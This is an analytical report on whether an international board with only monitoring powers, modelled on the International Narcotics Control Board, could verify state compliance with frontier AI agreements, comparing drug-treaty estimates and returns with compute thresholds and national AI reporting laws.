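# Could an international board that only monitors verify compliance with agreements on frontier AI?

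## The question and the background it needs

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) is a panel of 13 independent experts that monitors how states carry out the three United Nations drug treaties. The Board collects figures from governments, compares them, asks for explanations and publishes its findings. It cannot compel a state to comply. It is an open question whether a board with similar powers could verify compliance with an international agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The question has been a fairly practical one since September 2026.

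That month 22 political leaders signed a statement that the President of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability. The German chancellor signed, as did the prime ministers of Canada, Australia and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. Nobody signed for the United States or China, where the leading developers are. The leaders did not specify what powers the institution should have, and "enable verification" could mean anything from collecting national reports to inspecting data centres. A body modelled on the INCB (the "AI board", for short) would be closer to the first.

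This report asks whether an international board that only monitors could tell if states are keeping to an agreement on frontier AI that they have already made. Whether the states that matter want limits at all is a separate problem. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, points out that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where states have none. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) also sets aside whether relations between the United States and China leave room for a treaty, and asks what inspection a treaty would need if it existed.

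### The narcotics board

The Board descends from two bodies of the League of Nations. The International Opium Convention of 1925 set up the Permanent Central Opium Board, a clearing house for national statistics on the drug trade. A 1931 convention added the Drug Supervisory Body, to which each government sent an estimate of the drugs it would need for medicine and science. By the 1940s the two bodies clearly overlapped. Boister's *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2023), a historical note on the 1961 treaty of the same name, lists the excess of drug-control bodies among the reasons states decided to start afresh. The treaty replaced both bodies with the Board, which began work in 1968 with 11 members. A 1972 protocol raised the number to 13.

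The UN's Economic and Social Council elects the Board's members for five years and may re-elect them. Three must have medical, pharmacological or pharmaceutical experience and come from a list drawn up by the World Health Organization (WHO); governments nominate the other ten. All serve in a personal capacity and, according to a United Nations information note, "not as government representatives". The treaty bars them from any post that might impair their impartiality, and the Council can dismiss a member only if nine members of the Board recommend it. These formal rules make the Board fairly independent, though governments nominate most of the candidates.

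The Board's thirteen members need to meet only twice a year and cannot work through the figures of nearly every country in the world, so a secretariat in Vienna does the daily work. Its staff belong to the UN Secretariat, and the Secretary-General appoints its head after consulting the Board. The UN also funds the work. Atasoy (2025), the Board's president, told the Council in June 2025 that the UN's shortage of cash had kept the Board from holding its 142nd session in person and had delayed critical country missions. The shortage does not reduce the workload, which in 2024 included approving or setting more than 4,000 estimates for narcotic drugs. An estimate is a state's advance figure for what it will need in a year, and it then acts as a ceiling.

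The first of the three treaties, the 1961 convention, covers narcotic drugs such as opium, morphine, heroin, cocaine and cannabis. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 applies similar but looser controls to other drugs, including stimulants and hallucinogens. The 1988 convention deals with trafficking, money laundering and precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. Nearly every state has joined these treaties. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of government delegates, decides which drugs the 1961 convention covers, on the advice of the WHO. The Board does not make this decision for any of the treaties.

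In its annual report for 2025, INCB (2026) describes the treaties as aiming to keep controlled substances available for pain relief without feeding illicit traffic. This makes the Board a more interesting precedent for AI than it may look. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, comparing AI with arms control, observe that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Morphine is more like the chips, because it is both useful and dangerous. The Board tries to keep the supply of such drugs within the amount that legitimate users need, and has never had the job of eliminating it.

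The system rests on a principle called indirect control, under which governments regulate people and firms, and the international body supervises only governments. National authorities license poppy farmers and audit morphine factories under national law, then report to the Board. An AI board on the same principle would supervise the American and Chinese governments, not Google or Alibaba. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, does extensive checking of its own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 3,000 IAEA verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

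Drafts of the 1961 treaty would have let the Board make local inquiries and impose a binding embargo, but the delegates dropped both powers to protect their countries' sovereignty. The Board still has limited enforcement power. When it disagrees with a government about an estimate, it can publish its own figure. It can deduct one year's excess from the next year's allowance, and under Article 14 it can recommend that other states stop trading drugs with the country concerned. It cannot force a state to comply, or order other states to punish one that does not.

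There is also a dispute over whether the Board may judge compliance at all. INCB calls itself "quasi-judicial". In September 2022 Virginia Patton Prugh, a lawyer at the US State Department, told a meeting of the Commission that the treaties give the Board no authority to adjudicate whether states conform to them. She may well be right that "quasi-judicial" is the wrong label, but Article 13 of the 1961 convention directs the Board to examine national returns "with a view to determining whether a Party or any other State has complied". That reads like a mandate to verify at least the returns. The drafters of an AI agreement should settle the point in the text, because a government that dislikes a finding will first look for grounds to deny the board's authority to make it.

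The Board has a century of practice behind it, but it does not seem to come up often in writing on AI governance. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies, 35 existing institutions that authors commonly invoke and 24 that they rarely do. They sorted all of these into seven models, and the Board does not appear in their discussion of any model. The IAEA dominates. Other surveys also consider a wide range of institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) mentions precedents in civil aviation, climate science and particle physics, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on the chemical weapons inspectorate and the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates national rules against money laundering.

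No published proposal appears to use the Board itself as the model for an AI institution, so the comparison has probably not been defended or criticised in print. Two items in Maas and Villalobos's review come close to such a proposal. The first is the database of national import and export reports under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, which the review lists as a promising example that AI scholars have hardly explored. The second is a proposal by Trager and others for jurisdictional certification, in which an international body would certify national regulators and states would put up trade barriers against uncertified countries. Like the drug treaties, that scheme leaves governments to regulate their own firms, but it includes a penalty that the Board lacks.

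### What an AI agreement would limit

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights, which are set by training. A program feeds the model text, images or other data, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating these steps a great many times. The finished weights are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

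Deployment means putting a trained model to use. A developer may sell access over the internet while keeping the weights on its own machines, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. It may also use the model only inside the company, which a rule about "release" may not cover.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, defines frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing. By contrast, morphine is the same molecule it was when the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs was adopted in 1961. An agreement on frontier AI would need someone to revise its terms every year or so.

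Training and running a model both take calculation, which people in the field call compute. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. The calculation happens on AI chips, specialised processors that firms install by the thousand in data centres. A small example shows why compute attracts people who want something to count. Take 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and run them for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Their combined output cannot exceed

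10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP.

Real training runs reach only part of the chips' top speed. At 40 per cent, the total is about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. But an inspector can calculate the upper bound from the number of chips, their type and the hours they ran, without knowing the developer's software or data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives other reasons for focusing on compute. Large data centres are hard to hide, chips are physical goods whose movement states can restrict, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. The scientists concede that present techniques for looking inside a model are too weak to prove its inner workings to an outside party, so an inspector can measure the compute used in training far more easily than the properties of the resulting model.

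The agreements that states might write are many. Two specimen obligations can stand for them:

- The training rule: no training run above a set compute threshold without notice and approval.
- The deployment rule: no release of a model that has not passed agreed tests.

Both rules resemble measures in current proposals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the firms that rent out computing check the notice before granting access. PauseAI, a campaign group whose plan Maas and Villalobos include in their review, wants an international agency to approve both large training runs and deployments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose going much further by halting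 dangerous advances in capability altogether. A body that could not verify the training rule would have little hope of verifying such a halt. The leaders' call of September 2026 includes mandatory testing before deployment, as the deployment rule does, but it addresses that demand to companies, and under indirect control a legislature would first have to turn it into law.

To check the training rule, a monitor has to establish how much compute a run used and whether the run was approved. To check the deployment rule, it has to establish which model a firm released, whether that model is the one that was tested, and whether the tests were any good. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe the change from earlier arms control as a move from asking whether a substance is present to asking whether a capability is dangerous. Their description fits the deployment rule, but the training rule is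 an attempt to return to the earlier approach, with compute as something like the substance to be detected.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

The differences between these three terms matter for a board that has much of the first and very little of the last, though people often use the terms as if they named stages of a single activity.

Monitoring is collecting and examining information about what states do. Verification is reaching a justified judgement on whether a state complies, using evidence that the state cannot simply invent. Enforcement is penalizing a state that breaches its obligations, or compelling it to comply. This definition of verification is stricter than the one in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, which describes it as one party's ability to "attest" to the actions of another. A board could attest to a good deal using only a government's own figures.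 The stricter definition incorporates the scientists' own caveat that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

The drug treaties include a case of monitoring without verification. Governments must report the drugs they acquire for "special purposes", mainly to supply their armed forces. The Board receives those figures, but Article 13 forbids it to question them or express an opinion on them. If an AI agreement had a similar clause for military computing, the AI board would receive figures but could not question them to verify compliance.

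Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a good example of verification without enforcement from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, to confirm that none carried a banned missile. If one had, the inspectors could only have reported it to Washington. Verification can even work without regular monitoring. An engineer who leaves a laboratory with its training logs may prove a breach that no board was looking for, which is why the UN Scientific Advisory Board includes whistleblower protection among its methods.

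Enforcement can also happen without verification. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, saying it had broken its disarmament obligations. UN inspectors had not confirmed that the alleged weapons stockpiles existed, and searches after the war found none.

A sound judgement may still arrive too late. The War on the Rocks article lists timing among the things any scheme for verifying AI agreements must settle, along with what the monitors have to observe, who has to reveal it, and what other secrets are exposed in the process. Timing is especially awkward for the training rule because the Board works largely in annual cycles, while a training run may take months. If a board learned in March that a state had let an unapproved run go ahead the previous summer, it would have verified a breach, but the weights would already exist and could be anywhere.

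Nuclear inspectors check a state's declaration for both correctness and completeness, and AI needs both checks too. A declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it includes everything the state should have declared. If a government declares three data centres with 60,000 AI chips between them, a visitor can test correctness by counting the chips in those buildings. Testing completeness means finding out whether there is a fourth data centre. In the drug trade, even an honest government's declaration can be correct but incomplete. Its morphine figures may be accurate to the kilogram while farmers in a valley it does not control sell opium to traffickers. A board that works from reports can check correctness more easily than completeness, because every report gives it something to test but no starting point for finding what was left out.

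### The argument in five premises

The case that an AI board could do the job, spelled out, has five premises:

1. States pass the laws that the agreement requires, and apply them.
2. The AI board can check states' reports against records that those states do not control.
3. The quantity that states report tracks what the agreement limits.
4. Undeclared activity leaves traces, and the AI board may use them.
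5. A published finding changes what states do.

The first premise comes from indirect control, which means the AI board gets its information from governments and not directly from developers. Unless national law requires a developer to tell its government about a large training run, the government may have nothing to pass on. The second premise concerns whether the reports are correct. In the drug trade, one country's export is another country's import, so two governments report the same shipment and comparing their figures can expose a false one. Chips leave the same kind of record when they cross borders, but a training run need not cross any border, so there may be no second government's report to compare.

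The third premise hardly needed defending in drug control, because when a treaty limits morphine and states report kilograms of morphine, the reported quantity is the limited one. With AI, states would report chips and FLOP, but they worry about what the resulting models can do. A board might count every operation correctly and still miss a dangerous model trained with little compute. The gap between what states report and what worries them is wider still for the deployment rule, because compute counts cannot show that a model passed its tests.

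The fourth premise, about completeness, depends on a technical question, whether a hidden data centre leaves traces, and a legal one, whether the AI board may act on them. A hidden data centre draws power and gives off heat, and somebody had to buy its chips. Whether the board could act on a satellite image or a newspaper report depends on the terms that states gave it.

Verification needs all four of these premises, because strength in some does not make up for failure in another. For example, perfect customs records will not reveal a data centre full of domestically made chips, and a perfect inventory of chips will not show whether a model is safe to release. The training rule depends most on the second and fourth premises, and the deployment rule on the third.

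The fifth premise differs from the others because it determines whether verification is worth having. A board that reached a well-founded judgement would have verified something even if every government ignored it. Verification can also be useful for more than punishing cheats. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists letting states demonstrate that they comply among its purposes. A government that would hold back from a large training run only if its rival did the same would find a credible report of compliance as useful as a report of a violation.

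## How a treaty works when only national law can carry it out

A treaty provision is non-self-executing in a country when courts and officials there cannot apply it until the legislature passes a law to carry it out. They can apply a self-executing provision as soon as the treaty takes effect for that country. The same text can be self-executing in one country and not in another, because each constitution has its own rule on how treaties enter national law. The first premise of the case for an AI board is that states pass and apply the laws the agreement requires. This premise matters wherever a provision is non-self-executing, which for an agreement on AI would be almost everywhere.

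In the United Kingdom, a treaty does not change anyone's legal rights or duties until Parliament legislates. Dutch courts apply a treaty provision directly if its content can bind everyone, and they set aside Dutch statutes that conflict with it. The United States constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but judges still ask whether the people who made a treaty meant it to work without legislation. Congress settled that question for the Convention on Psychotropic Substances by declaring, in the 1978 statute that carries it out, that the treaty was not self-executing.

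A treaty binds a state internationally whether or not it needs national law to take effect domestically. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not use its own law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty. But its courts may not have to enforce an international obligation, as the case of José Medellín, a Mexican on death row in Texas, shows. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners, including Medellín, of their right to consular help, and that it must review their convictions. The US Supreme Court agreed in 2008 that the ruling was an international obligation of the United States, but held that Texas courts did not have to follow it because no statute had made it domestic law. Texas executed Medellín that August. The following January the international court found that the United States had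 breached an order to prevent the execution.

Whether a court can apply a treaty directly depends on the treaty's wording as well as the country's constitution. Even a Dutch judge could not apply "Each party shall license its large data centres", because it does not settle who issues the licence or what happens to a firm without one. An AI agreement built on indirect control would consist largely of sentences like that. An AI board would therefore learn very little from the agreement's entry into force and would have to follow what each legislature did next.

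### What the Single Convention makes states enact

Article 4 of the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* requires its parties to take "such legislative and administrative measures as may be necessary" to carry out the treaty at home and to co-operate with other states. They must also limit the production, trade, use and possession of drugs "exclusively to medical and scientific purposes". Each state can mostly choose its own measures, but it has to achieve this limit.

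Article 17 requires each party to maintain a "special administration" to apply the convention. The one-sentence article sets no minimum for staff, budget or powers, so a health ministry with one pharmacist could probably claim to comply. Article 18 requires parties to send the UN Secretary-General the text of their drug laws, a yearly report on how the convention is working in their territory, and the names of the authorities that may approve imports and exports. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, not the Board, decides what information governments must supply under this article.

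The licensing rules are stricter. Article 29 requires a manufacturer to have a licence for itself and its premises, and to obtain periodic permits that specify which drugs it may make and how much of each. Article 30 extends licensing to trade and distribution and requires prescriptions for supply to individuals. Article 34 requires manufacturers, traders, hospitals and scientists to record each time they acquire or dispose of a drug and to keep the records for at least two years. These records stay in the country, where national inspectors can compare them with the actual stock.

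A periodic permit is close to what the training rule would need. The permit would name a developer, a data centre, a period and a maximum amount of compute instead of a quantity of morphine. The drafters of an AI agreement should be more careful about copying the exemption of state enterprises from the licence requirement in Articles 29 and 30. The exemption does limited harm in the drug trade, because state factories must still keep records and the state must still file returns. In AI, a defence ministry or a state-owned firm might well carry out the training run that other countries most want to know about.

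The penal provisions are the most flexible part. Article 36 requires each party to make the intentional production, sale and possession of drugs outside the treaty's terms punishable, with prison or a similar penalty for serious offences. This duty is "subject to its constitutional limitations", and the same article leaves the definition, prosecution and punishment of offences to domestic law. Article 35 requires parties to co-operate on police and judicial matters with due regard to their constitutional, legal and administrative systems. Jelsma and Armenta (2015), in *The UN Drug Control Conventions*, a primer from the Transnational Institute, add that none of the three treaties obliges a state to punish drug use as such. The 1988 treaty requires states to make possession for personal use a crime, but only within the limits of their constitutional principles.

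This latitude probably helped the treaties win nearly universal membership. It also makes it harder for the Board to judge whether national laws comply, because a lenient law may be either a permitted variation or a breach, and a government can often make a reasonable case that it is permitted.

### Cannabis

The limit to medical and scientific purposes leaves countries much less room. Jelsma and Armenta explain that the 1961 treaty gave countries 25 years, ending in 1989, to abolish even traditional uses of cannabis. In December 2013 Uruguay became the first country to legalise cannabis nationally for non-medical use, and Canada followed in October 2018. Germany has allowed adults to possess and grow small amounts since April 2024, and non-profit growing clubs have operated there since that summer. All three remain parties to the treaty.

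The day after Uruguay's Senate voted, the Board announced that the law broke the drug conventions. It said much the same of Canada when legal sales began, and in its annual report for 2022 it made the general argument that a non-medical market is incompatible with Article 4. It has not gone as far as recommending an embargo on any of these countries.

The Board could read all three governments' statutes, but only Canada agreed with it about what the treaty required. Canada's foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, told a Senate committee in 2018 that legalisation would put the country in contravention of some of its treaty obligations, but said it was consistent with the treaties' broader goals. Uruguay argued that a regulated market would serve the conventions' real aims because it would protect health and human rights better than prohibition had. Germany said its law was compatible with the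 treaties. It had first planned licensed shops across the country, which would have been much harder to defend, but reduced the plan to home growing and clubs after talks with the European Commission.

Uruguay created an institute to license cannabis growers and register buyers, and Canadian licence holders report their stocks and sales every month to a federal tracking system. Judged by the treaty's articles on administration, licensing and records, these may be among the better regulated cannabis markets in the world. They fail on the purposes for which the two countries let people use the drug. An AI board that worked from a checklist of institutions could wrongly pass a country that had a regulator, a licence form and a register of training runs but approved every application.

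The United States breaches the limit through the laws of its states. Voters in Colorado and Washington legalised non-medical cannabis in November 2012, and about half of the states now permit it. Federal law still prohibits the trade, but the Supreme Court does not let Congress order a state legislature to pass or keep a criminal law, so the federal government cannot make Colorado outlaw the trade again. After the 2012 votes, the Board urged the federal government to ensure compliance throughout the country. In 2014 William Brownfield, then the State Department's senior official on drugs, replied in effect that the conventions were flexible enough to tolerate national experiments, and that his government could hardly object to other countries' experiments when American states were conducting their own.

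The constitutional argument is a reasonable response to Article 36, which is subject to constitutional limitations, but a weak one to Article 4, which has no such clause. The federal government could have shut licensed cannabis shops under its own statute, but from 2013 the Justice Department told its prosecutors largely to leave them alone. Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its provinces as well as its ministries, as the United States had learned in the Medellín case. The Board is probably right in this dispute, but its position has not led to the closure of any shops in Denver.

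These breaches were all easy to find, because legislatures debated them on television and published the results. It is harder to detect when a country's practice departs from its statutes. In the Netherlands selling cannabis is an offence, but since a change in the law in 1976 the authorities have tolerated coffee shops that keep to certain conditions. Someone who read only the statute would not know this, though they could find out easily, because prosecutors publish their guidelines and the shops operate openly. If a licensing authority quietly stopped visiting factories, there would be no such public evidence. The treaty lets the Board propose a study inside the country, but the government decides how to carry it out and must approve any expert the Board sends.

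### What AI developers have to report

Several jurisdictions already require AI developers to report something. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who is covered | What goes to the authorities | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training | Notice within two weeks that a model meets or will meet the threshold; serious incidents | European Commission | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |
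| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Incidents within 72 hours; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
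| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Systems above 10^26 FLOP that meet further criteria | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | Ministry of Science and ICT | In force since January 2026, with a grace period on fines |
| China, generative AI measures | Public services able to influence opinion or mobilise people; no compute threshold | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Cyberspace Administration of China | In force since August 2023 |
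| White House accord | Six signatory companies | No regular report among the dated commitments | None | Voluntary; first deadlines 31 December 2026 |

The gap between the European threshold of 10^25 operations and the American one of 10^26 can determine whether a developer has to report a training run. The same 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of top speed, together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would reach the European threshold in about 29 days and the American one in about 289. A developer that trained a model on this cluster for 100 days would have to notify the European Commission if it meant to market the model in Europe, but would not have to notify California's authorities. This comparison does not show whether either threshold identifies the dangerous models.

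The EU AI Act comes closest to the half of the training rule that requires notice. A developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before the training run ends. It must also record the compute used in technical documents that the Commission can demand. Because the Act is an EU regulation, it applies directly in all 27 member states, which largely avoids the problem of non-self-executing law within the Union. But the developer does not need permission to train, and the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act also governs models placed on the European market, so a company that keeps a model for its own use may have no obligations to the Commission.

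California and New York do cover some internal use. California's law dates from September 2025 and, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, has applied since the start of 2026. It requires incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. In New York, the deadline is 72 hours from when a developer has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has happened, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Such incidents include the loss of control of a model, or the theft of its weights, that causes death or injury.

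Large developers in New York will also have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and update it every year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable chance that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The bill text on the New York State Senate website requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework. This lets the Attorney General enforce a company's own promises, but it also allows the company to promise rather little.

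The content of these reports is a bigger problem for an AI board than their timing. According to Wiley Rein's summary, before deploying a new model, a New York developer must publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, along with summaries of its risk assessments. The summary lists no duty to report how much compute the training took, how many chips it used or where they were. Whether the law applies depends on compute, which the developer calculates itself. If an AI board asked for a national report on large training runs, the government could not complete it from New York's files.

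The penalties are modest. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the final amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by 90 per cent. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The smallest company that counts as large has annual revenue just over $500 million, so New York's maximum for a first violation is about 0.2 per cent of its revenue for the year. The European maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

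It would also be hard to get information out of New York. Developers may submit their quarterly summaries confidentially, and the new office may share them with other government agencies. From January 2028 the office must report to the Governor and legislature, but in anonymised and aggregated form. These rules sensibly protect trade secrets and security. But the United States would be the party to a treaty, and to report to an AI board, the federal government would depend on offices in two states for much of its information.

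Congress may pre-empt state AI laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft from September that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI firms and allow the government to stop unsafe releases. Neither draft has become law. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterms, though they think the new Congress could set a federal standard.

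Pre-emption could help an AI board or seriously harm it. A single federal statute would make the government that signed the agreement responsible for collecting information, and the Senate draft's blocking power is closer to the deployment rule than anything now in force in the United States. But a statute that cancelled the state laws and put little in their place would leave the federal government with less to report than California has today. The federal government already lost one source of information in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order requiring developers to notify it of training runs above 10^26 operations. International reporting based on an executive order could end just as quickly.

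The White House accord does not fill the gap. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. (Later accounts list SpaceX, which owns xAI.) The original text had no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports deadlines that the companies have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

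Outside auditors could eventually matter a great deal, since they would see records that no state office now receives. But Stan points out that they have no deadline for finishing their work. The dated commitments also do not require them to give their findings to the government, and the only body with a stated role in reviewing compliance is a company's own board. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation. That description is accurate, but it also means the accord cannot satisfy the first premise, because a government cannot promise other governments that its companies will keep doing something they are free to stop.

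South Korea and China have actual laws, with different gaps. Korean developers above the threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and send the results to the ministry, but the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. China requires a security assessment before certain services reach the public, so it is one of the few countries with a working official check before release. But the assessment deals largely with what a model may say, and the rules do not cover a model that a company develops without offering it to the Chinese public. An AI board would find a well-staffed regulator in Beijing, but the regulator's files would not show whether developers were complying with an agreement on frontier AI.

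### The same law in two countries

Suppose two countries, North and South, pass identical laws requiring developers to notify a national office of every training run above 10^26 operations and to state the compute accurately. North gives its office 60 engineers who may enter data centres and examine power bills and training logs. South gives the job to two officials who file the forms.

In the first year, North's developers carry out 13 large runs and notify the office of 12. The office's engineers find that three of the 12 notices understated the compute, and they discover the thirteenth run through an unusual power bill. South's office receives nine notices, and nobody checks them. North then reports 13 runs and four violations to the AI board, while South reports nine runs and no violations.

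If the board has only the statutes and the returns, South looks better behaved than North, but its clean record could make the board suspicious. If South's developers misstated their compute as often as North's, in a quarter of notices, a regulator that caught every error would find nothing wrong in nine notices only about 7.5 per cent of the time (0.75^9 ≈ 0.075). That is a good reason to write to South's government, but not enough for a finding against it, since South's developers may be more careful or may have learned from North's fines. The calculation also does not cover runs for which nobody filed a notice.

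The board would learn more if it also asked how many inspectors each office employed, how many sites they entered and how many cases they opened. South could invent some of those answers, but it would have more trouble inventing a line in a published budget, or court judgments against companies that can be asked whether they paid. An AI agreement could require such figures in the return. It could also set a minimum budget and staff for each national office; Article 17 of the drug treaty sets no such minimum. In New York, large developers will pay a pro rata assessment towards the department's cost of administering their disclosures, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A levy of that kind gives a regulator some protection if the legislature supports the law but is reluctant to fund it.

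### How much of the premise exists

Under this premise, the training rule requires every state with a capable developer, whether private, public or military, to make that developer give notice of a large training run and wait for approval. The state also needs an office that can check the notice and legal authority to send the result abroad. Europe requires notice, with exceptions. None of the laws in the table makes a developer wait for approval to train, and none was written to supply information to an international monitor. For the deployment rule, China requires a check before release, but the check covers the wrong subject, and the United States has a draft bill in the Senate.

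This is a smaller problem than it seems, because states usually pass such laws after they join a treaty, to carry it out. Recent laws suggest that they can do so reasonably fast. New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the final version takes effect 18 months later, after two rounds of bargaining with the Governor. Legislatures on three continents have already defined a threshold and named an authority to receive reports, which is much of the drafting that an agreement would require.

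The weaker half of the premise is that national regulators will apply the law. The European Commission has had the power to fine general-purpose model developers only since August, South Korea is not yet fining anyone, and New York's law has not taken effect, so there is almost no evidence yet on whether these offices can catch a false report. An AI board set up now could confirm within weeks that a state had passed the required law, but to learn whether anyone obeyed it, the board would need figures it could check against a source outside the regulator's own files.

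## How the narcotics board checks what states report

The second premise is that an AI board can check states' reports against records those states do not control. The narcotics board does this for drugs by comparing each government's figures with those of its trading partners, which requires no inspectors.

### Estimates

The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961, as amended by the Protocol* (1975) contains the rules now in force. Article 19 requires each party to send the Board yearly estimates for each drug, covering the amount the country will consume, the amount its factories will turn into other drugs, the stock it plans to hold on 31 December and any addition to the government's special stocks. Countries that grow opium poppies or make synthetic drugs must add details, such as the location of the fields and the planned output of each factory. Each government must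 also explain how it worked out its figures. If demand rises during the year, it can file a supplementary estimate and explain why.

Under Article 12, the Board examines each estimate and may require the government to complete or explain it. It then confirms the figure, or amends it if the government consents. A later amendment to the 1961 United Nations text also lets the Board publish its own estimate when it disagrees with the government.

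If a state sends no estimate, the Board sets one, where possible with the government's help. In 2024, 33 countries operated on estimates that the Board had set, according to INCB's *Report of the International Narcotics Control Board for 2024* (2025). A government therefore cannot avoid a limit by failing to file. It cannot avoid one by staying out of the treaty either, because the parties have agreed not to export drugs to any country beyond its estimate. The UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026), a press release on the Board's latest annual report, gives this universal reach as the reason the system works.

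### Returns and the ceiling

A statistical return is the report a government makes afterwards. Article 20 requires import and export figures within a month of the end of each quarter. All other figures, including production, consumption, seizures and year-end stocks, are due by 30 June of the following year. The Board may require more information to complete or explain a return, except on drugs for special government purposes.

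Article 1 counts a drug as "consumed" once somebody has supplied it for retail distribution, medical use or research. A box of tablets therefore counts as consumed when it reaches the pharmacy, and the returns do not cover what happens to it after that.

Article 21 turns the estimate into a ceiling. For each drug, in any one year,

manufacture + imports ≤ consumption + use in making other drugs + exports + additions to stock + special purposes.

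On the right-hand side, consumption, use in manufacture and special purposes count only up to the amounts in the estimate, and additions to stock count only up to the planned level, so a state cannot raise its allowance by consuming more than it said it would. The exporter's own estimate does not limit exports, but the foreign buyer's estimate must have room for them. If the state still has an excess at the end of the year, the Board deducts it from the next year's allowance.

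### The papers behind a shipment

Article 31 sets out what has to happen before a drug can legally cross a border:

1. The importing government issues an import certificate, which approves the purchase.
2. The seller takes the certificate to its own government. That government may not knowingly allow a sale beyond the buyer's estimate. If the sale is within the limit, it issues an export authorisation stating the quantity, the two firms, the deadline and the number of the import certificate.
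3. One copy of the authorisation travels with the drugs, and the exporting government sends another to the importing government.
4. The importing government sends the authorisation back, with a note of how much actually arrived.
5. Both governments include the shipment in their quarterly returns to the Board.

Customs officers must detain any consignment that has no export authorisation, and a country that the drugs pass through must also see a copy. Many governments now exchange these documents through an electronic system that the Board provides, which makes them harder to forge. INCB's *Contribution to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs 2024 mid-term review of progress* records 73 cases in five years in which the Board helped governments check whether papers for psychotropic substances were authentic or the deals behind them were legitimate.

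These separate reports are hard to falsify because a corrupt official in the importing country's health ministry can alter that country's return but not the exporting country's files. To hide a shipment completely, somebody would have to falsify both governments' records in the same way.

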